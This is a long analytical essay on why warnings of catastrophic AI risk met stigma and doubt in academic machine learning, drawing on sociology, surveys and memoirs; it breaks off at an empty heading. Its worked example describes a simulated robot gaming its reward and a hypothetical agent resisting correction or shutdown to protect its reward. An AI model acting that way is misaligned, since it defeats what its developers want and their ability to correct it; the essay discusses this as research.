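# Stigma, Legitimacy and the Academic Reception of Catastrophic AI Risk

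## What do stigma and legitimacy mean for a research topic in machine learning?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk covers only the catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, and extinction is the clearest case. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

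For years, catastrophic AI risk had an awkward place in academic research. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They offered several possible reasons. The problem involves too many people, present and future, for one researcher to take on. Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do. Work that bears on extinction usually bears on smaller problems too, and authors tend to explain it in terms of those. And the idea first became popular as science fiction, which put some academics off. Only the last reason looks like stigma, because the others would have kept the topic small even if nobody had thought less of the people who raised it.

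### The problem and the communities around it

Much of the technical work on catastrophic risk concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarize the usual argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. As AI systems become more capable, the argument goes, they will increasingly take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. An agent with almost any distant goal has a reason to accumulate resources, so its aims are likely to conflict with human welfare. Researchers illustrate this argument with small cases in which a system learned during training to pursue something its designers had not wanted.

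Two overlapping communities did much to develop and fund this work. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers. It became a main funder of AI safety work, primarily through Open Philanthropy. That grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds work on global health and farm animal welfare. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason well about uncertain questions and correct for known biases, and many early arguments about AI catastrophe appeared there.

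### Stigma

A research topic carries a stigma when people penalise it or its researchers because of a label or association, whatever the quality of the work. The idea owes most to the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Stigma* (1963) discusses former prisoners, psychiatric patients and people with disabilities. Goffman first described a stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", then qualified this because the same attribute can discredit one person and be ordinary in another. He quotes a professional criminal who checked that nobody he knew was watching before he entered a public library, something a middle-class boy would do without a thought. Similarly, an interest in human extinction might help a researcher at an institute funded by effective altruists but hurt the same researcher in a university department.

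Goffman also noticed that a stigma grows because people who find one fault in someone tend to assume a range of others, and may read a defensive reply as further proof of the fault. A researcher who insists that the danger is urgent could therefore confirm a colleague's impression that they are a zealot.

Stigma by association is the discredit a person suffers for being linked to a group or idea already held in low regard. Goffman's examples include the wife of a psychiatric patient and the family of a hangman. The discredit weakens with each step away from its source, but it still gives people a reason to avoid or end such ties. For a researcher, the tie might be a co-author, a grant or a citation of a forum post.

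The online companion *Bodies* notes that the ability to impose a stigma depends on social, economic and political power. A well-funded topic can therefore still carry a stigma if the people who look down on it decide what conferences publish.

The comparison has limits. Goffman wrote about people whom others regarded as not quite human. A machine-learning researcher with an unpopular topic faces nothing comparable, and can usually drop the topic or describe it in other words. *Resituating Erving Goffman*, a critical re-reading of Goffman's book, finds that scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to the historical setting of his account.

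### Legitimacy and boundary work

Legitimacy is a field's shared assumption that a topic is proper to study, publish on and fund. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of it. Something has pragmatic legitimacy when it serves its audience's interests, moral legitimacy when people judge it right or proper, and cognitive legitimacy when it is so familiar that people take it for granted. Machine translation has all three. Companies want it, few researchers think it improper to work on, and no author has to explain why anyone would study it.

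Suchman's theory concerns organisations, but *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter Suchman co-wrote, suggests that much of it may apply to other things. The chapter describes four states. An organisation is "accepted" when nobody thinks to question it, "proper" when someone has examined it and approved, "debated" when people openly disagree about it, and "illegitimate" when the prevailing view is that it should change radically or cease to exist. Being accepted is more secure than being proper. The chapter illustrates this with the old saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. IBM was the standard, and a manager who chose anything else had to give reasons. A topic can lack this security merely because it is new, in which case its researchers have to explain it more, but that does not mean it is stigmatised.

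The chapter also distinguishes challenges to performance from challenges to values. In research, this is roughly the difference between "this experiment does not show what you claim" and "nobody should be working on this". It also distinguishes what individuals privately judge to be proper from what the group treats as valid. Most members of a field might think a topic reasonable while each behaves as though the field did not. Outsiders such as state agencies, professions and the media can also shift the group's view, since they confer legitimacy. A government safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems and funds or conducts research on their risks, is another possible source of legitimacy.

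Scientists also defend the boundaries of their fields. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people routinely separated science from non-science in practice, even as philosophers still argued over how to define science. Schools taught chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics. He calls it boundary work when scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to exclude some other activity, with authority, jobs and money at stake. They choose different characteristics for different opponents. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was empirical when he argued against the clergy, and theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering.

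Of Gieryn's cases, phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's character, comes closest to a dispute over a research topic. The Edinburgh phrenologist George Combe was popularly regarded as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists accused him of putting a quasi-religious mission ahead of inquiry, and said that he and his allies relied on popular opinion instead of expert judgment. Critics also complained that his theories were too vague to test. Combe replied that most of the experts had already declared their contempt for phrenology, and he compared himself to Galileo. He lost the dispute and did not get the university's chair of Logic. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the School of Arts, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological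 ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist.

The anatomists had positions to protect, but phrenology was also wrong, and some of the objections to it were good. The philosopher William Hamilton experimentally tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Critics can be both self-interested and right, so evidence of boundary work doesn't by itself show that they were unfair.

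People draw boundaries inside AI safety too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety researchers often speak as if the field were about catastrophic risk from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Some critics object instead that the field is defined by a community rather than a subject. Where the boundary falls affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them governments consult as experts.

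### How academic machine learning gives standing

Academic machine learning is made up of researchers, at universities and elsewhere, whose standing depends mainly on publishing at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Researchers submit papers anonymously. Several reviewers score each paper, typically on qualities such as soundness, clarity and significance, and a more senior researcher weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. The large conferences reject most submissions. Accepted papers tend to be cited more, and hiring committees and grant panels treat both papers and citations as evidence of quality, so even a small penalty at review could add up over a career. The researchers who win posts and grants then supervise new students and review new papers.

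Reviewers also like experiments and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, so readers can check whether a new method beats an old one. Arguments about machines that nobody has built do badly by this standard. Critch and Krueger judged in 2020 that the AI systems of the day were too limited to threaten human survival, so nobody could yet directly observe the outcome they wanted to prevent. A reviewer who rejects a paper for lack of experiments is applying a rule about method. That rule may be too strict, but it is not a stigma if the reviewer applies it to speculative papers on every subject.

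### One experiment, two introductions

Suppose a researcher trains a simulated warehouse robot by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The researcher wants the parcels shelved, so she gives the robot one point each time it puts a parcel on a shelf. After long training, the robot shelves a parcel, takes it down and shelves it again, repeating this until time runs out.

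*R* is the number of points, and *U* is the number of parcels on the shelves at the end. With fifty parcels, a robot that does the job scores *R* = 50 and *U* = 50. The looping robot might score *R* = 400 and *U* = 1. Training raises *R*, which the researcher can compute, but beyond some point it leads to reward gaming, in which *R* rises while *U*, which the researcher cares about, falls.

The researcher can introduce the study in two ways. A catastrophic-risk framing presents the research as a step towards preventing an AI catastrophe. The researcher would open with loss of human control, arguing that a far more capable agent in charge of a power grid might pursue a badly chosen measure just as single-mindedly, and resist correction because correction would reduce its reward. The warehouse is then a safe place to study the problem early. An experiment-first framing presents the same kind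 of research as the study of a failure that can be measured in existing systems, and leaves out the catastrophic motive or puts it second. The researcher would open instead with wasted training runs and unreliable robots, and would offer a way to detect when *R* and *U* diverge.

The two versions share the same simulator, code, results and proposed fix, but differ in their title, opening page and the works cited there, and perhaps in which reviewers volunteer to read the paper and whom they assume the author associates with. Critch and Krueger regard this double relevance as an advantage because it gives people with different concerns a reason to collaborate.

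But the catastrophic-risk framing also adds the claim that a toy robot can teach us something about far more capable agents. A reviewer may doubt that claim on its merits. Critch and Krueger warn that safety techniques that work on present systems may fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. A lower mark for significance could therefore simply reflect disagreement with that claim. A lower mark for the soundness of the experiment would be harder to defend, because the experiment is the same under either framing.

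### Three signs of stigma

*The same claim is received differently depending on its author or label.* The cleanest test is to send the warehouse paper to several hundred reviewers, randomly give each reviewer one of the two introductions, and collect separate scores for soundness and significance. A third introduction with an equally ambitious but more familiar motive, such as preventing deaths in hospitals, would help to show whether reviewers object to AI catastrophe in particular or to any large ambition attached to a small result. To test the effect of the author, the experimenter would keep the text the same and change the affiliation, for instance from a university to a non-profit with rationalist ties. Ordinary conference records are weaker evidence because authors choose their own framing, and those with the strongest results may choose differently from the rest.

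*People say less in public than in private.* Goffman separates the discredited, whose stigma others already know about, from the discreditable, who can still hide it. A researcher who worries about extinction but has never said so is discreditable, and has to decide whom to tell. Comparing signed statements with anonymous surveys roughly measures what people hold back. A list experiment measures it better, because even the surveyor cannot tell what most respondents think. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could cause human extinction". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 25% of a comparable group agree when asked to sign their names, the gap suggests that about 15% hold the view but won't say so publicly.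 Researchers may also keep quiet because of an employer's rules or a dislike of press attention, so the survey would need to run the same test on another contested question for comparison. It would also help to ask respondents what they think their colleagues believe, since researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field.

*Working on the topic harms a researcher's career whatever the quality of the work.* To test this, an analyst could follow doctoral graduates from the same departments and years, with work of similar quality but on different topics, through job applications and grant decisions. Quality is hard to measure because a stigma may itself reduce citations, the obvious measure. An analyst who matches researchers by citation count could therefore compare strong researchers on the stigmatised topic with weaker ones elsewhere, and would underestimate the penalty. Independent experts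 would have to grade the work without seeing its label or its citations. Departures from universities are ambiguous evidence because AI companies and safety organisations also recruit these researchers, and someone who leaves may have had a better offer. Records of who applied for an academic post and who got an interview would be more informative than records of who stayed.

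## How did AI researchers receive warnings of catastrophe before 2023?

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI, one of the field's main scholarly societies, asked the panel to examine "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent critics of warnings about AI catastrophe.

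*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the discussions of a panel that Horvitz co-chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel's members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The chairs associated such ideas with novels, films and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. One subgroup suggested that AI scientists tell outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems.

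This looks like boundary work that separates AI scientists from novelists and futurists. The chairs also gave little of the reasoning that they wanted scientists to share. But the members read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and they agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that technical work could show how likely one was, which suggests that they were not merely embarrassed by the subject.

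The members also had a reason to feel little urgency. They met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, and the chairs contrasted the two meetings. The biologists had recently learned to modify genetic material and had just been through a moratorium on the research, while AI scientists openly called the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

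Selman gave a franker account in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2015. He wrote that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel felt they were "too alarmist" and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to technical progress. After more than fifty years, computers were starting to see and hear, so researchers could connect perception to existing planning and reasoning methods. If he is right, much of the panel's doubt was about the pace of progress and changed with the evidence. He added that researchers still had no consensus on what to do.

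Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running project of that name, known as AI100, back to the panel. AI100's report on AI in 2030 denied that any race of superhuman robots was coming, in a sentence that began "Unlike in the movies". IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* cites this passage as a surprising case of AI researchers claiming that superintelligent AI is impossible.

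### Russell, Bostrom and the open letter

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, began to speak publicly about catastrophic AI risk in 2013, on a panel at a large AI conference. In April 2014 he published a newspaper article on it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. He was concerned that a system better than people at achieving objectives might do something unforeseen and irreversible if people specified its objectives badly, even if the system was neither conscious nor malicious.

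Later in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which described a similar danger at book length and argued for starting work on it well in advance. The book sold well, and Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates all voiced concern around this time. Much of the press then treated the subject as a contest between celebrities and experts, as in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher and then quoted people who were.

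One of these was Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who objected that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". A machine can be very good at solving problems without having aims of its own. This is a good objection to stories in which a clever computer spontaneously develops such aims. It works less well against Russell's argument, in which people give the system an objective and let it act without supervision, so the disagreement is partly about what developers will choose to build.

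Other critics mixed argument with dismissal. In January 2015 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" (Polhemus 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). He also argued that runaway growth in intelligence might stall because some of the problems an intelligent system has to solve are NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems, and the time needed can grow so fast with the size of the problem that better hardware helps only a little.

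The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, by the Center for Genetics and Society. Horvitz and Selman signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that was then becoming dominant in the field. A blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015), also lists Etzioni as a signatory.

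These signatures are weak evidence about anyone's view of catastrophe, because almost any researcher could support the letter's talk of enormous benefits and of avoiding "potential pitfalls". An attached document on research priorities was more troubling, explaining that a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz both signed, but a forum thread, *(misleading title removed)*, quotes them as saying that doomsday scenarios belong more in "the realm of science fiction". Participants in the thread disagreed about whether the two were dismissing the long-term risk or calming a public alarmed by films. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) blamed journalists for the alarm.

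### Overpopulation on Mars

The most famous dismissal came from Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, worked on it at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. He is usually quoted in a short form that sounds like plain ridicule: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports this version from a conference in March 2016.

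Ng had made the comparison at greater length a year earlier in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the robotics site Robohub listed on 27 February 2015. He says that people may well colonise Mars in a few hundred years, that overpopulation and pollution there might then kill many people, and that someone could accuse him of not caring about those deaths. He answers that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

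Ng also explained why he thought AI was in a similar position. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning works very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He saw no realistic path from the software he was building to software that "turns evil", and said this might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

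Ng's reasons would apply to a warning from anyone. They assume that dangerous AI is very distant and that nobody can usefully prepare for it from so far away. If the first assumption is wrong, his comparison fails. Ng also talked about evil and sentient machines, which Russell's argument doesn't require, so he was partly answering a different argument. The interviewer, who described Musk and Hawking as not intimately familiar with the technology, encouraged this by setting Ng against them. Yet the same article mentions that Demis Hassabis, who was as much an insider as Ng, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google.

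### A poll of AI fellows

To try to settle what experts thought, Etzioni had AAAI send an anonymous survey in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. Eighty replied, including Hinton. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

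| Answer | Share | Respondents, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, where he wrote that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so the 92.5% who chose one of the last two answers could not be very worried.

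Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Their main objection was that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had used that answer as evidence that Russell was not worried. The same numbers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

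Dafoe and Russell are clearly right that a person can think something is forty years away and also think it is dangerous. They compared it to climate change, which nobody proposes to ignore just because its worst effects are decades away. They also cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This single case, chosen because the expert was wrong, shows that confident experts can be badly mistaken about timing, but not how often they are.

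Their evidence about what experts feared was thin. They cited an earlier survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had approached the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. But Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that only 29 of the hundred had taken part, so "more than half" may mean about fifteen people. The largest group in the full sample of 170 was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, who typically expected human-level AI sooner than the other respondents did.

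Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, ran a larger survey in early 2017. He asked when there would be a 50% chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 among 200 authors from leading AI conferences and 2039 among readers of a news website. Ng and Etzioni were therefore describing a real expert view when they said dangerous AI was far off. Walsh also urged researchers to dampen public expectations, because AI funding had collapsed before when progress fell short of them. Researchers who remembered those "AI winters" had a reason to dislike dramatic predictions about AI, whether of utopia or extinction.

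Etzioni quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom for this, and in his reply to Dafoe and Russell he agreed that everyone should avoid personal attacks and judge claims about risk by data. The comparison is one of the few remarks from these years that clearly concern the person rather than the argument, but a single remark by an unnamed fellow cannot show how common the attitude was.

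People who worried about AI also used dismissive labels. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared doubt about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, listed "AI Risk Denialism" among his keywords and suggested ways to reduce such doubt among AI researchers. A critic with an argument like Ng's might reasonably have resented this.

### A student in Montréal

David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES and writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, describes what AI researchers said to each other privately in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. In 2013 he began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montréal, where Bengio was one of his supervisors. By his own account, he had entered the field largely because he feared human extinction. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it.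 He found that most of them had not thought about it.

At first Krueger kept quiet about his views. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked the group what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, and Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. After *Superintelligence* came out, he writes, virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation, and virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. He remembers Bengio blaming the fuss on people who "read too much science fiction", and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

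The best evidence in Krueger's memoir is an email from early 2015, which he reproduces. Bengio had played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the interview to the lab's mailing list, with an article criticising the open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the letter's research document lacked urgency and guessed that it had been toned down to win wider support. He also told the list that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". The discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

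Krueger describes this as coming out of the closet. In Goffman's terms, he went from discreditable to discredited, because others now knew about his view. But the professor wrote eleven emails on the subject to Krueger, a master's student, which would be unusual for someone who thought it wasn't worth discussing. The thread suggests that people in the lab found Krueger's view strange but were willing to argue with him.

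Krueger recalls that from about 2016 the mockery largely gave way to polite indifference. That year a group of researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on failures that people could study in ordinary machine-learning systems, and a leading machine-learning conference held a workshop on AI safety. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, Krueger would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would call this cool and start talking about computer vision. He felt as though they thought he was in a cult and were tactfully changing the subject. He may have been right, but researchers are often polite about work that doesn't interest them, and someone who expected human-level AI in 2061 might have had little to say about it.

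Krueger also remembers that Russell's support helped less than he had hoped, because deep-learning researchers wrote Russell off as a "GOFAI" researcher. The term is short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that were dominant before machine learning. Russell's standing looked decisive from outside the field, where Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a blogger's review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, called the book "crystallized proof" that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. But according to Krueger, Russell's textbook counted for less in Montréal, because Krueger's colleagues thought its kind of AI had lost. If so, Russell was penalized for a label, but the label came from an old rivalry over methods and had nothing to do with science fiction or effective altruism.

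Krueger says that Hinton and LeCun also played down the risk in these years. Bengio soon moved from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing, and thought it was probably good for a few people to work on it. Hinton and Bengio later came to take the risk much more seriously.

Krueger's memoir is one man's testimony, written more than a decade after the earliest events, and he is not neutral. He says he initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and the podcast For Humanity introduces him as a safety advocate with a new non-profit. The memoir covers one laboratory in detail and others hardly at all. It records ridicule but not damage to a career, since Krueger stayed in the field, began a doctorate and became a professor. His success does not show that the ridicule was harmless, because a student driven out by it would be less likely to write such a memoir.

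### What researchers wrote and what they told a survey

Because Krueger co-wrote ARCHES, its remark about the lack of technical agendas on existential risk does not independently confirm his memoir. Critch and Krueger also meant only that they had found no technical agenda that named human extinction as the problem and worked from there. They knew of several agendas on AI safety and compared at least five of them, published between 2014 and 2018, including one about aligning superintelligence with human interests. They also acknowledged a large body of thinking on existential risk, much of it informal or non-technical.

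Authors may have left out extinction because they expected ridicule, or because researchers in their field were not in the habit of writing about harm. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who complained that researchers viewed their own work through "rose-colored glasses" and wanted peer reviewers to require a discussion of negative effects.

A survey from the same period seems to give a very different picture. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 68% said AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did, and only 3% were not at all familiar with the idea.

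Before answering this question, respondents read a broad definition of safety research as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving as the operator intends. The examples were making algorithms interpretable, making systems robust to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and aligning their behaviour with the operator's true intentions. The definition did not mention extinction or loss of control. A researcher who wanted more reliable medical scanners could answer "more" and still agree with what Ng had said about Mars. Respondents were also comparing against current effort, so someone who thought the danger small could still believe that it deserved more attention than the little it got.

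In a similar survey in 2016, only 47% wanted safety to have a higher priority. That survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and one of its four examples was research on long-term existential risks. The 21-point difference might therefore be because mentioning existential risk reduced support. It might equally be due to the other changes in wording, or to researchers having seen more AI systems fail in practice in the three years between the surveys. Zhang and colleagues warn that the definitions may have caused the difference.

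Of the respondents, 47% wanted more safety research even when the definition mentioned existential risk, in the same year that Ng repeated his Mars comparison and Etzioni declared the experts unworried. Public dismissals were therefore a poor guide to opinion across the field. The other researchers were not necessarily hiding their views, since journalists tend to quote famous people with memorable lines.

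Seniority may also explain part of the gap. In the 2019 survey, a third of the respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of a sample of those who did not reply. The respondents' average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work, was about 14, against about 20 for the non-respondents. Ng, Etzioni and LeCun were much more senior. The survey and the newspapers may have reached different people. The researchers who ran the survey also had some stake in the subject, since Dafoe was one of them and Open Philanthropy was among the funders.

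Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of several problems over the next ten years. Preventing critical failures, such as a regional power outage lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash, was among the top five. Researchers rated it slightly higher than the American public did, but they rated making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" significantly lower. Respondents were evidently willing to worry about very large accidents when given concrete examples. Zhang and colleagues would have had to show the old definition to a random half of respondents to find out whether the words "existential risk" put them off.

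## Did association with science fiction, effective altruism and rationalism slow academic engagement?

The term "existential risk" can put off machine-learning researchers who associate it with science fiction films, with effective altruism, which they may distrust, or with a rationalist website they have never had a reason to read. A researcher may be put off by one of these associations but not the others, and each would slow academic work in a different way.

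### Science fiction

Most people know the science fiction story in which machines turn on their makers, so they can dismiss a warning about AI as another version of it before hearing the argument. The machines in these stories also tend to hate people. A researcher can therefore reject the idea of hateful machines, as Ng partly did when he talked about evil software, and feel that they have answered the argument for AI risk.

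Fears of AI catastrophe do resemble science fiction. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, trace these fears back through Isaac Asimov's robot stories to *Frankenstein*, and describe most thought about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative. Vernor Vinge, who also wrote science-fiction novels, popularised the term "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to understand, in a 1993 essay. The astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil on the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Rees was himself concerned about catastrophe, and wrote this in *Our Final Century*, a book about whether humanity would survive the next hundred years. Burden et al. also take AI catastrophe seriously, but they think Rees's scepticism was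 perfectly reasonable because no formal framework or observations supported the ideas.

Researchers had also grown tired of correcting the public. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about risk and found that they very often complained about how the public saw their field, because they kept meeting people who were afraid of the Terminator. Someone who has spent years telling relatives and journalists that AI is nothing like the film will probably hear the extinction argument as the same mistake, this time from a colleague. Gates tried to prevent this misunderstanding by explaining that the argument concerns an indifferent system, which might harm people the way people step on ants.

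### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Association with effective altruism and rationalism leads listeners to discount the speaker. If most of the people who warn of a danger belong to one movement and take money from the same few donors, a listener may count their agreement as one opinion instead of many. This is sometimes sensible, because people who learned an argument from the same forum have not necessarily checked it independently. It becomes stigma when the listener discounts an experiment or a proof, which anyone can check, because of who paid for it.

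In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 essay in Transformer, Krueger said that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment researchers as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the best-known funder in the network the essay criticises, so the outlet had a reason to be gentler than it was.

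The comparison with religion keeps coming up. Rees thought of the Rapture, and Krueger suspected that people took him for a member of a cult. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, wrote that an advocate who is trying to convert you can feel like a Jehovah's Witness at the door. These complaints are about manner, and they had some basis, because effective altruists did recruit, including through student groups and career advice. But a zealous advocate can be right, so the complaints have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

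Academics also objected to what rationalists believed. According to Transformer, LessWrong hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and has endorsed some unsubstantiated claims, such as the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Krueger wrote on the forum that such claims lead some established researchers to place its members on "mount stupid", a joke name for the stage at which people know little but are very confident. An academic who reads one bad post and expects the rest to be bad is inferring many faults from one, a tendency Goffman described. But readers do the same with any source that has disappointed them, and few have time to do otherwise.

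The discount probably grew after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His Future Fund had supported many people and organisations concerned with AI. Critics who had called the movement odd could now say that a fraudster had funded it. The fraud has no bearing on whether alignment is a real problem, so a reviewer who thought less of an alignment paper because of FTX would be a clear case of stigma by association.

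It is hard to say how often that happened. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so academics had reasons to change their opinion of AI risk in both directions at once. Hobbhahn's and Gates's conversations with academics took place before the collapse, so they cannot show its effect. Ties to effective altruism remained contentious in government, where they became an issue at the US standards agency NIST in 2024, but that is not evidence of how machine-learning reviewers behaved. The collapse also removed a large source of grants, which would have slowed research even if nobody's opinion of the movement had changed.

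### Arguments on a forum

Arguments that exist only as LessWrong posts can go unread by academics even if nobody looks down on the forum. Academics mostly read papers, and those papers rarely cite such posts. Posting an argument there also does little for its author's CV, and a doctoral student who cites the post may have to explain to a supervisor what it is.

The doctoral students and postdocs to whom Hobbhahn sent material on AI safety tended to take papers seriously, even without peer review, but not blog posts. They were therefore not relying on quality control, since an unreviewed paper may have had no more of it than a post. They may have preferred papers because an abstract and a list of related work make it quicker to see what is new. Or they may have taken the format as a sign that the author was a fellow academic, which is closer to stigma.

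The forums had entry requirements of their own. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong's moderators review every new member's first contribution by hand, and members then vote posts up or down. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer reports that a job in alignment is not enough to earn it. A professor with a long publication record would therefore start near the bottom. This left academics and forum members with separate systems for deciding whose work deserved attention, and standing in one counted for little in the other.

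### Hobbhahn's conversations

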